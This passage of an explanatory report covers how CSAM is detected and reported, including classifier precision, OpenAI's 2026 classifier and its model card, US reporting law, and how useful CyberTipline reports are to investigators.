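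The company has to decide how many differences between two hashes it will still count as a match. A higher limit finds more copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Amazon's retracted reports resulted from a high limit, so a "hash match" isn't proof unless the reader knows how strict the comparison was.

A company needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and OpenAI warns developers that not every supplier provides both. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is available to eligible companies through the Tech Coalition, and YouTube offers a matching tool for videos. NCMEC and IWF supply lists. Thorn sells a product called Safer that combines several hashing methods with a classifier. Smaller companies have often struggled to combine these tools and lists. ROOST is a nonprofit that builds free safety software, and its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*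 (2026) attributes the difficulty to scarce documentation and an opaque process for getting access.

Hash matching can't find new images. An organisation adds a hash to a list only after somebody has found the file and a trained person has confirmed what it shows. An image generator produces a new picture for each request, so no list contains a matching hash. There is also no match when someone alters an ordinary photograph of a schoolgirl, because neither the original nor the altered version is on a list.

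Hash matching still has uses against AI-generated material. NCMEC keeps a separate list of hashes for this material, which companies can use to stop known images from circulating again. AI companies also receive a lot of older material. OpenAI said in September 2025 that some users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a description of it. If the file is already on a list, hash matching can detect it before the model answers.

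### Scoring new files

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then scores each new file. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier that the content moderation company offers with Thorn. The software first turns the image or video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and deletes the original. The classifier then uses the embedding to give each possible class, such as CSAM or not CSAM, a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. Google's Content Safety API, a similar tool, ranks files by how urgently someone should review them.

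The company chooses a threshold, and the software flags every file that scores above it. Recall is the share of all CSAM that gets flagged, and precision is the share of flagged files that are CSAM. Lowering the threshold raises recall because the software misses fewer abuse images, but it normally lowers precision because the software also flags more innocent pictures.

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged file. A company can set a low threshold if it only holds an upload until someone has looked at it, but it needs a very high one if it closes accounts automatically. A supplier's recall figure is of little use to a buyer without the precision, and neither figure is of much use without the threshold at which it was measured.

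Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting new CSAM, and says Thorn's and Google's account for the overwhelming majority of those that platforms have disclosed using. Because the market is small and possessing the test material is a crime, suppliers have had little reason to publish rigorous results and customers have had no lawful way to check them. General moderation software is not a substitute. OpenAI's standard moderation model has a category for sexual content about minors, but it works only on text, and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to the model.

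### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 are abuse images. Its classifier has a recall of 85%, so it catches about 85 of them. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent pictures.

In a set of one million uploads that includes 100 abuse images, the classifier finds 85 of the abuse images and misses 15. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 uploads, or about 1,000 innocent pictures. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,085 flagged files. Only about 8% of these are abuse images, a figure known as the classifier's precision, even though it correctly passes 99.9% of innocent pictures.

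Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because software that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of these uploads and would find no abuse.

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of uploads that are abuse images. In the table, the classifier and the total of one million uploads stay the same, and only the prevalence changes.

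| Abuse images among 1,000,000 uploads | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (one in two) | 425,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 (one in 100) | 8,500 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 (one in 1,000) | 850 | 999 | 46% |
| 100 (one in 10,000) | 85 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 (one in 100,000) | 8 or 9 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Developers usually test classifiers on collections with many abuse images, because they couldn't measure recall reliably with only a few. These tests resemble the top row, while most ordinary services are probably closer to the bottom. A supplier can therefore truthfully report 99.9% precision while a customer finds that most flags are false.

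For half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of one in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0085%, nearly twelve times lower. The company could lower the rate by raising the classifier's threshold, but it would then miss more than 15 of the 100 abuse images. Otherwise it needs a better classifier or people to check the flags.

### OpenAI's classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier along with the first model card for a tool of this kind. Approved organisations can use it for free. According to ROOST, they must have a way to review flagged files and report them to NCMEC, a condition other free tools usually share. ROOST's program Coop provides both and works with the new classifier, so a small company could set up the whole process without buying software. It would still have to pay and look after its reviewers.

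A company can't lawfully collect abuse images to build a product, so OpenAI relied on NCMEC's help with training data. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the partnership let OpenAI train and evaluate the model on access-controlled material from past cases. Newsroom America reports that NCMEC also helped with the design.

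This arrangement gives OpenAI confirmed examples that few other developers could obtain. But the classifier is trained on cases that reached NCMEC, and companies had already detected most of them. If the test images came from the same files, they will also resemble the training images more closely than a new platform's uploads would.

Duplicates can also inflate test results. The same picture can appear in thousands of reports, and if copies of a training image end up in the test set, the classifier's score will partly reflect memorization. OpenAI's model card (2026) has a section on removing such copies (deduplication).

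The classifier scores how likely each image is to be CSAM and gives a separate signal for whether it may be AI-generated CSAM. OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has a specific signal for this. Separate outputs are sensible because a reviewer needs to know both whether an image is illegal and whether a child in it may need help, and a single score would mix the two up.

OpenAI tested the classifier offline on a fixed set of images kept out of training. The card reports these results separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by the child's apparent age, race and sex. OpenAI also tested the classifier on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abuse images, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

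The last two findings, fewer files to review and a higher share of correct flags, describe the same improvement, though news coverage presented them as separate. If the old tool flagged 100 images, the new one flags 52. Both sets contain the same number of abuse images, so precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

The new classifier flags 52 images, so it can have found at most 52 abuse images, and the old tool found roughly the same number among the 100 it flagged. Nearly half of the old tool's flags, at least, must therefore have been wrong. Some of the wrongly flagged images were presumably private pictures that a stranger at OpenAI then had to open. The old tool may have been Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI said in September 2025 that it used on uploads.

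A doubling doesn't show how precise the new classifier is. Precision could have risen from 4% to 8% or from 45% to 87%, which would mean very different workloads. Finding "roughly the same number" of abuse images doesn't show that recall is high either, because nobody knows how many both tools missed. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) also points out that the results may differ on other services. Users of a dating app or a file-storage service would upload a different mix of images from the screenshots, documents and snapshots that ChatGPT receives.

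Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and their results measure different things.

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of material |

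The result from fal, which runs image and video models for other developers, is the most encouraging. Its 72% precision is far above the 8% in the worked example, and may be an underestimate because some of the other flags could have been known CSAM. But the figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a company that acted on those alone would miss any CSAM that scored lower. An AI image service may also receive many more abusive requests than an ordinary website, which would raise precision.

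The result from invideo AI, which makes a video generator, is harder to interpret because a ban depends on the company's rules as well as the image. SafetyKit's 90% figure doesn't measure how many innocent cartoons the classifier flagged. Some of the drawings it found may also be legal in the United States, if they show no real child and aren't obscene.

OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, who depend most on other people finding the abuse because they can't report it themselves. OpenAI also hasn't tested the classifier on video, although AI-generated videos increased far more than still images in 2025. A company could run it on single frames, but nobody has published how well that works. OpenAI also says that a score can't establish that an image is CSAM and that an expert has to look at it.

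### Missed images of Black children

The most troubling result in the model card is that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. At those rates, it would miss about 39 of every 100 abuse images of Black children, compared with 10 to 16 for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that if the test set is representative, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should now investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Other suppliers don't publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers are better or worse. Researchers have found racial disparities in other moderation software, and Rodriguez and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect similar disparities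 in these classifiers.

Its authors have some connection to the product. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected its own software to the classifier for the launch. They had also campaigned for model cards before OpenAI published one, so they had reason to welcome it. But they don't play down the disparity, and the figures come from OpenAI.

The cause of the gap isn't clear. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the images in that group may have been darker, blurrier or of a different kind. The labels may also be part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so "Black" covers children who look very different from one another. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

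Companies that use the classifier can't easily correct the gap. A lower threshold would find more images of Black children, but it would also send reviewers more innocent pictures of people of every race. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require software to estimate a child's race before deciding whether the image shows abuse, and those estimates would sometimes be wrong. Better training data is a more promising remedy, but only a few bodies, such as NCMEC and the police, can supply it.

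The comparison with OpenAI's older tool could also mislead users, because a new classifier can find as many abuse images in total as an old one while finding fewer images of one group and more of another. Ruling this out requires running both classifiers on the same images and comparing their results for each group.

Safe Online's *Evaluating AI tools with ethics, fairness and purpose in mind* describes an evaluation method that would treat such a disparity as a central result. Researchers at the University of Bristol developed it for tools meant to detect CSAM in encrypted services. They judge a tool by its accuracy and precision, and also by its fairness, trustworthiness and suitability for the setting where a company will use it.

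In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of all such classifiers. Rebecca Portnoff is leading ROOST's new research on their accuracy. An independent test would need a body that can lawfully hold the images and suppliers willing to let it run their software. A supplier that expects to come last has reason not to take part, and the first to publish its own faults risks criticism or lawsuits, which ROOST calls a "tragedy of first movers". OpenAI has now published first, so other suppliers can at least no longer object that nobody does it.

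### Telling synthetic images from real ones

Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image shows abuse, investigators want to know whether there is a child to rescue. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the classifier at a briefing in Washington as a way to cut the noise that tiplines and investigators work through. In the short term, most of that benefit will probably come from fewer false flags, because AI-generated files are still a small part of what NCMEC receives.

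Software can learn to detect the statistical traces that generators leave in images, but it tends to do worse on images from generators it wasn't trained on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) measured this effect using fakes that had circulated online in 2024 instead of ones made in a laboratory. The best open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than on older tests on a standard measure of how well they separate fake from genuine pictures. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

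Ordinary viewers are not very good at identifying AI-generated images. For *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Trained reviewers should do better. But image generators have improved since both studies, and neither used abuse images, so they don't establish how accurate OpenAI's signal is.

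Some companies attach a record of origin or an invisible watermark to the images their systems produce. An intact mark is good evidence that AI was involved, but many generators don't add one, so an image without a mark may still be AI-generated.

The reliability of an AI label, like that of a CSAM flag, depends on prevalence. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector correctly labels 90% of synthetic abuse images and wrongly labels 5% of real ones as synthetic. The table applies these rates to 10,000 abuse images from two sources. In the first, 1% of the images are synthetic, about the share IWF found in 2025. The second is a hypothetical image-generation service where 80% are synthetic.

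| 10,000 confirmed abuse images | 1% synthetic | 80% synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images labelled synthetic | 90 of 100 | 7,200 of 8,000 |
| Real images labelled synthetic | 495 of 9,900 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Share of "synthetic" labels that are wrong | 85% | 1.4% |

The same detector is therefore fairly reliable at the image-generation service but nearly useless on the open web, where most of the images it labelled synthetic would show real abuse. An agency that gave every "synthetic" image a low priority would delay its review of 495 real ones.

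Mistaking a real photograph for a synthetic one is the more dangerous error, because a new photograph may show a child whom someone is still abusing. Technically Optimistic's *Performance* puts this case first in its list of harms that detection tools have to find. If police set the picture aside as synthetic, the abuse may continue while the file waits. Mistaking a synthetic image for a real one leads to the wasted search that the government warned of in *Anderegg*. A detective can discover that mistake and move on, though the lost time could become serious with enough synthetic images.

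Investigators should require much stronger evidence to treat an image as synthetic than to treat it as real. Even an image correctly labeled synthetic may be an altered photograph of a real child who needs help.

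## Filing reports that investigators can use

Finding an abuse image helps a child only if the resulting report gives police information they can act on. Federal law requires companies to send the report but lets them decide nearly everything that goes in it.

### What the law requires

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider to report an apparent CSAM offence as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning an offence, reporting is optional. Much of the section's present wording comes from U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* (2018).

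The U.S. *REPORT Act* (2024) added enticement and child sex trafficking to the offences that providers must report. It also requires providers to keep the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days, which matters because police may take months to reach a case. For a first knowing and wilful failure to report, the Act raised the maximum fine from $150,000 to $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. A large company that fails again can be fined $1 million.

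These fines don't apply to companies that file poor reports. The statute lists details that would help investigators, such as the user's identity and location, but since 2018 it has left their inclusion to "the sole discretion of the provider". A company can therefore meet its legal duty to report with a report that is almost useless. Section 2258A also says expressly that providers need not monitor their users or "search, screen, or scan" for offences.

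The duty fits AI systems imperfectly. It appears to cover photorealistic synthetic images, because the federal definition of child pornography includes computer images indistinguishable from a real minor. But the list of offences a company must report leaves out section 1466A, the obscenity offence, so a company apparently needn't report an obscene drawing of an invented child. It is less clear whether a company must report a request that its system refused. The request may be an attempted offence, which the company must report, or only a sign of a planned one, which it needn't. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company reports both uploads and requests. Another AI company could lawfully take a narrower view of what it must report, and its lower count would look better.

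The REPORT Act greatly increased reports of the offences it added. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports about child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. Reports of online enticement reached 1.4 million in 2025, up 158% in a year. Yet Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Microsoft, Google, Discord and X to ask why their total reports had fallen since the Act, according to Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025). A company can lower its total by combining reports, as Meta did in 2024, so a fall is not necessarily a sign of neglect.

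### What a useful report contains

OpenAI organises its reporting standard around who, what, where and when. NCMEC's complaints about eight large companies, which sent 81% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025, show why each part matters. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, released the complaints in April 2026, and the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises them.

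"Who" covers the suspect's account, email address and phone number, and anything that helps identify the child. In a chat between several users, it may not be obvious which one is the child, and NCMEC found that Roblox often failed to specify this. "What" covers the file itself, its hash and, for an AI system, the prompt. xAI now includes relevant image-generation prompts in its reports.

Finding where a user is usually starts with an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Many customers of one internet company can share an address at the same moment, so the address alone may lead to a long list of households. A port number, which distinguishes their connections, can narrow the list to one, but only with an exact time. A report that gives the hour without the time zone could point to the wrong household. Meta (2026) told Grassley in a letter that it began sending port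 numbers in January 2025 and now gives all its timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time.

Investigators can use hashes and device identifiers to connect cases. A hash can show that two suspects had the same file, and a device identifier can show that one phone was behind two accounts. OpenAI asks companies to provide both when they have them and may lawfully share them. The CyberTipline's form is a small obstacle because, as Pfefferkorn pointed out in January 2026, it had no specific field for a perceptual hash.

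Conversations are harder to report well, because a single message such as "are you home alone?" could be innocent or threatening. Police also need evidence of the child's age, and often evidence that the adult knew it. Meta's software estimates users' ages and sometimes flags a user as a likely child even though they claim to be an adult. Police told Meta that its reports didn't explain the estimate well enough to persuade a judge to approve a demand for records. Meta now includes at least 30 messages in every text-based report, partly to capture any message in which the child gives an age. Snapchat has also added more chat history to its reports. NCMEC had complained that Snapchat's chat reports lacked substance, and when police gave feedback on Snapchat reports, they judged more than 80% of them unusable.

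OpenAI wants companies to send enough of a conversation to make its meaning clear while avoiding "broad over-collection", but it doesn't suggest how many messages to send. A run of thirty messages could include a lot about the child's friends and health and still miss the one that gives an age. Companies would do better to choose the messages that show the ages, the sexual request and any plan to meet. The messages left out needn't be lost, because the law already requires providers to preserve reasonably accessible material that gives context to a report, and police can get a warrant for it.

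Companies should also mark how urgent a report is. OpenAI suggests a flag for signs of imminent harm, but a flag is useful only if companies use it sparingly and support it with details. NCMEC found that even reports Grindr had marked as high priority often lacked a location. It also faulted Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases. Both complaints can be fair, since a narrower rule will sometimes leave out a child in danger.

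xAI's figures suggest how much work companies could save by bundling their reports. The company sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and later resubmitted its past reports with fuller details, covering 28,255 users. If those are the same reports, it had filed nearly five for each user.

Bundling can also cause problems. In 2025, a fault in how Meta combined media files added gory material unrelated to child abuse to its reports. A company that waits to collect everything a user has done may also delay an urgent warning. It can avoid this by reporting at once and sending a supplement later, as OpenAI says it does when abuse appears to be continuing.

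### Two reports of the same incident

In a hypothetical case, a man uploads an abuse photograph of a girl to an AI image service and asks for an altered version. The service refuses. He tries three more photographs of her, and in his last request he mentions that she will be staying with him at the weekend. The service could lawfully report this in two very different ways.

| | Unusable version | Complete version |
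|---|---|---|
| Format | Four reports, one for each file | One report covering the whole incident |
| Who | A username | Username, email address, phone number and device identifier, with a note that he seems to know the girl |
| What | File names and a ticked "Generative AI" box | The four files, their hashes, and every request and refusal |
| Where | Nothing | IP address and port number for each upload |
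| When | Date of the report | Exact time of each upload, of detection and of the report |
| Human review | Not stated | An employee viewed all four files |
| Role of AI | Not stated | Origin of the photographs unknown; the service produced no image |
| Priority | None | Urgent, because he may have access to the girl within days |

With the first version, NCMEC can't tell which police force should receive the reports, so it can only make them available to federal agencies. An agent who picks one up would have only a username, and would have to demand the man's details from the company before doing anything else. The ticked box might even lead the agent to think the girl is synthetic.

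With the second version, NCMEC can pass the case to the right task force on the same day. An investigator can ask the internet provider who was using that address and port at that time, and check the answer against the phone number. The man's own words also give police a reason to find the girl before the weekend.

Police could ask the company for whatever a report leaves out, but they seldom seem to. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to NCMEC. Even if every request had concerned child abuse, that would be one request for every 159 reports. Many reports concern people abroad, and one request can cover several accounts, but in most cases the investigator probably never sees more than the company chose to send.

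### Why a person should view the file first

The human review that OpenAI recommends is mainly meant to make reports accurate. Amazon, which had to retract more than a million reports, now has people check its matches from the public web before it reports them. TikTok and Discord had also been sending NCMEC material unrelated to child abuse.

The other reason is constitutional, and the blueprint doesn't mention it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search someone's private files, but it doesn't restrict a company that searches on its own initiative. Under the private-search rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), police may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. A detective can therefore open a file that a company employee has already opened. If only software has checked the file, the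 detective may be the first person to look at it, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that requires a warrant.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four pictures attached to an email with the hash of a known abuse image. AOL sent the unopened email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four pictures. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC counts as part of the government for this purpose, and that its analyst had searched more than AOL had. The courts later upheld the conviction because they found that the analyst had acted in good faith.

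In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of the defendant's email attachments with images that its employees had already reviewed, but nobody at Google or NCMEC opened his copies. An officer then opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the officer had learned more than Google's match had revealed, and overturned the conviction. The Second Circuit took a similar view of a Google match in 2024, but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have ruled the other way, reasoning that a hash match already makes the content of a file almost certain.

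That argument would be much weaker for a new AI-generated image, because a classifier's score is only a probability and nobody at the company has ever seen a copy. Even courts that accept hash matches might require a warrant, so human review matters more for synthetic images than for known ones. The CyberTipline form has a field for whether the company viewed the file. If the company leaves it blank, a careful investigator will get a warrant even if an employee looked.

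The same body of law helps explain why Congress doesn't order companies to search. If it did, a court could treat the companies as government agents and their scans as warrantless searches, and defendants could then try to exclude the evidence.

Human review takes a lot of staff time. Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. At one minute each, checking them would take about 183,000 hours, or about 90 people working full time for a year. The number of people needed would really be several times higher, since many reports contain more than one file and nobody should look at such material all day. Meta could afford to pay them, but a small company might struggle. It could reasonably have its reviewers check only new material and report exact matches with known files automatically, as long as it said so in the report. Police in some parts of the country would then need a warrant to open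 the matched files. The blueprint doesn't discuss this compromise.

### Reports without a location

More than 10% of the reports that companies sent in 2025, at least 2.1 million, didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. Amazon's retracted reports account for about half of these, so the overall rate for other companies may have been nearer 5%, though it was far higher at some.

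NCMEC names twelve service providers that each made at least 100 reports and left the necessary information out of more than half of them. The Senate committee published a similar list from NCMEC, with percentages, but it has only nine names and the two lists don't fully match. The table combines them.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Share with a usable location | On NCMEC's list of twelve? |
|---|---|---|---|
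| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 0% | Yes, but improved in early 2026 |
| xAI | 135,000 | Under half | Yes, but improved in early 2026 |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% | Yes, but improved in early 2026 |
| Invoke AI | 2,838 | 0% | Yes |
| Streamable | 1,596 | 39% | Yes |
| Lightspeed Systems | 1,549 | 0% | Yes |
| Box | 1,131 | 12% | Yes |
| Redgifs | 1,042 | 0% | Yes |
| Internet Archive | 820 | 17% | No |
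| Zoom | 768 | 45% | Yes |
| Character Technologies, Padlet and Wizz | At least 100 each | Under half | Yes |

Four of the companies on NCMEC's list develop or run AI systems: Amazon AI Services, xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies. OpenAI is on neither list. Grindr's reporting had worsened since 2024, when 35% of its reports included some location.

xAI's case shows how quickly a company can fix the problem once it decides to. More than 90% of its reports were originally unusable because they said too little about the user. According to the Senate committee, NCMEC raised this with xAI's staff and then had to go over their heads to X Corp. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for xAI, gives a friendlier account, in which the company arranged a meeting promptly after hearing the complaint in late 2025. Either way, it had resubmitted the reports with fuller details by 10 January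 2026 and rebuilt its software to include names, email addresses and IP addresses where available.

All eight companies have since made changes, according to an August 2026 letter from NCMEC summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Discord now sends port numbers. Grindr has resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to resubmit another 54,000, together more than half of its 2025 total. Grindr had also planned to correct its use of escalation flags by the summer, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire* (2026).

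The committee credits Grassley's inquiry with these results, and NCMEC's letter supports that in general terms. But xAI resubmitted its reports three months before the inquiry opened, and several of Meta's changes date from 2025. The summary also doesn't include the share of reports police can now use, which would be the best measure of improvement.

Some bad reports reach the police through no fault of the company that filed them. Meta and NCMEC had agreed that some lower-priority chat reports should not go straight to the ICAC task forces. In January 2026 Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there anyway. Meta says fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by roughly 45%.

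### Saying whether AI made the image

Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked only about one file as AI-generated for every 14 that NCMEC's staff marked, even though the form has let companies mark individual files since October 2023. NCMEC says the label is critical to how police sort and investigate reports.

OpenAI proposes that companies sort material into three groups: confirmed or high-confidence AI, suspected AI, and unknown. An AI company that finds an image its own model made can put it in the first group, because the company has a record of generating the image. A social network with only a detector's score should usually choose "suspected", and a storage service with no evidence either way should choose "unknown". The three groups are better than a single checkbox because they let investigators tell a record of generation from a guess.

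The labeling scheme still has two weaknesses. A company would use "unknown" both for a file it tested without reaching a conclusion and for a file it never tested. The first category also combines images whose origin a company can prove with images that only scored highly on a test. Mistaking a real photograph for a synthetic one is the more dangerous error, so it would be safer to keep "confirmed" for proven cases.

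The three labels also describe only where a file came from. An investigator can't learn from them whether someone made the file from a photograph of a real child, or how AI was involved in the incident. A separate field for the role of AI would have made Amazon's reports much harder to misread.

### OpenAI's own reports

OpenAI publishes its counts every half year. TechStory gives the figures for the first half of 2024, and OpenAI gives the later ones.

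| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by 69% in the second. More people were using ChatGPT and OpenAI's detection was changing, so the counts can't measure how much misuse increased. OpenAI also counts supplements to earlier reports as separate reports.

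OpenAI recommends bundling related files, but the last column shows an average of one piece of content per report, which doesn't show that OpenAI bundles its own. Some of its reports may still contain many files, offset in the average by others that contain only text or a supplement. The blueprint also came out in April 2026, halfway through the latest period. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of users it reported.

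Counts from other AI companies are also hard to interpret. Fernández wrote in April 2026 that xAI had already sent more than 127,000 reports that year, but in July the company gave a total of 73,604. The higher number may include the reports xAI resubmitted in January.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Someone banned from one service can open an account on another, and the second company won't know about the first company's report. Lantern, a programme the Tech Coalition launched in November 2023, lets companies warn each other. Participants upload "signals" that they have connected with child exploitation, such as email addresses, usernames, web links or the hashes of files. Other participants can check whether these signals appear on their own services and decide for themselves whether anyone has broken their rules. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links that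 helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts.

Sharing can also produce better reports. An AI company may know what a user asked for but have only a throwaway email address, while a social network may have the same person's phone number and location. But the companies can't just exchange their reports, because the 2018 Act limits disclosure of a report's contents mainly to NCMEC and law enforcement. NCMEC may pass on hashes and web addresses from reports to help other providers stop abuse, but a company that receives them still has to make its own inquiries.

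The main danger is that one company's mistake could cause an innocent person to lose accounts on several services. Participants should therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for a ban. They should withdraw the signal if the original company finds it was wrong.

None of the blueprint's 14 recommendations specifically covers this kind of sharing. OpenAI does tell developers who build apps on its models when one of their users tries to make or upload CSAM. It gives them a chance to ban that person, and it bans developers who let a pattern of abuse continue.

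## Sorting reports and finding the child

Even when reports are complete, NCMEC has millions to sort through, and its most important job is to pick out those in which a child may be in danger now.

### What NCMEC does with a report

NCMEC's software compares incoming files with those its staff have already labelled, so that nobody has to look at a matching file again. In 2025, companies sent 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. More than three-fifths of the files were therefore repeats.

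Analysts then examine newer material and note anything that should raise its priority, such as violence or the presence of an infant. In 2025 they labelled an average of 40,000 files a day. They review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list NCMEC shares with companies. The list had grown to 12.1 million hashes by the end of the year.

Hash matching saves a lot of work, but it doesn't help much with the most urgent cases. Often nobody has labelled the pictures of a child who is being abused now, and a threatening conversation may contain no pictures. NCMEC finds these cases through companies' own flags, internal alerts and staff who read the chats. In 2025 it escalated one report in every 400, which came to more than 53,000, or about 145 a day.

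A delay of hours in handling a report can matter. In 2025, more than 800 reports of online enticement involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. NCMEC also received an average of 137 reports a day that year of financial sextortion, in which an offender gets a sexual image from a child, often a teenage boy, and demands money. It knows of at least three dozen boys in the United States who have killed themselves after this crime.

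NCMEC also decides which police force should receive each report. Most go to police in 170 other countries and territories, some through Interpol. In 2025, 1.9 million reports went to individual US states. For another 153,000, NCMEC knew only that the user was in the United States, and it made those available to federal agencies. Police in the US and abroad can read reports, prioritize them and pass cases to other forces in NCMEC's Case Management Tool.

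| NCMEC's figures for 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Received | 21.3 million |
| Escalated as urgent | More than 53,000 |
| Linked to users abroad | About 16.4 million (77%) |
| Linked to the United States | About 2 million (9%) |
| Origin unknown | About 3 million (14%) |
| Classed as "referral" | More than 18.8 million |
| Classed as "informational" | More than 4.5 million |

A "referral" contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report either contains too little or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. The two classes total 23.3 million reports, 2 million more than the CyberTipline received. NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. Its *Data Insights* says the figures are rounded and subject to revision, but rounding can't account for 2 million reports. NCMEC may count a report twice if it goes to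 police in two countries, or include some reports that arrived in 2024. Without an explanation, nobody can use the figures to work out what share of reports police can act on.

### Load and capacity

No official source seems to publish how many investigators the ICAC network has, how much federal, state and local funding it receives in total, or how many tips are waiting for attention. The Justice Department reported about 203,000 investigations and 12,600 arrests for fiscal year 2024, or about one arrest for every 16 investigations. Some of those investigations will have led to arrests later, and others will have ended without a suspect.

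The daily workload is easier to see in a single state. Utah's task force has more than 230 officers in 96 agencies and received over 11,000 tips in 2025, according to FOX 13's *Utah received more than 11,000 child sex abuse tips in 2025*. That is about one tip per officer each week. A single tip can require a legal demand to an internet company, a search warrant and weeks of work on the suspect's devices. Most of these officers presumably have other duties too, since the agencies average fewer than three each.

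Elsewhere, the number of tips has grown quickly. The Indiana Lawyer's *As online child exploitation tips climb, Indiana governor calls for tougher controls* reports that the state's task force received 29,635 tips in 2025, 38% more than the year before. The Washington Examiner's *Louisiana online child abuse tips up 1,200% in 10 years* reports that Louisiana's task force has been training local police and sheriffs' officers to help with the backlog. Officers have to deal with the tips whether or not abuse is growing as fast.

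The problem predates the current wave of AI material. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) examined the CyberTipline from the viewpoints of companies, NCMEC and police. They found that police were overwhelmed and often couldn't tell which of two similar reports would lead to a child in danger. They attributed this to incomplete reports, slow technical progress at NCMEC, and legal limits on who may open a file.

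Reports from several large companies have improved since then. The legal limits remain, because federal appeals courts still disagree about files that no company employee has viewed. Reports of online enticement, which are now far more common, are also harder to sort, because a person or a program has to read the conversation to judge how serious each one is. An officer who opens a picture of a toddler knows at once that the case is serious, but after reading a dozen chat messages she may still not know whether either person is a child.

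### Complaints about useless tips

NCMEC's complaints about eight large companies included the burden on police. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2026, NCMEC said that companies boast about how many reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information, and that this "wastes valuable and limited law enforcement resources".

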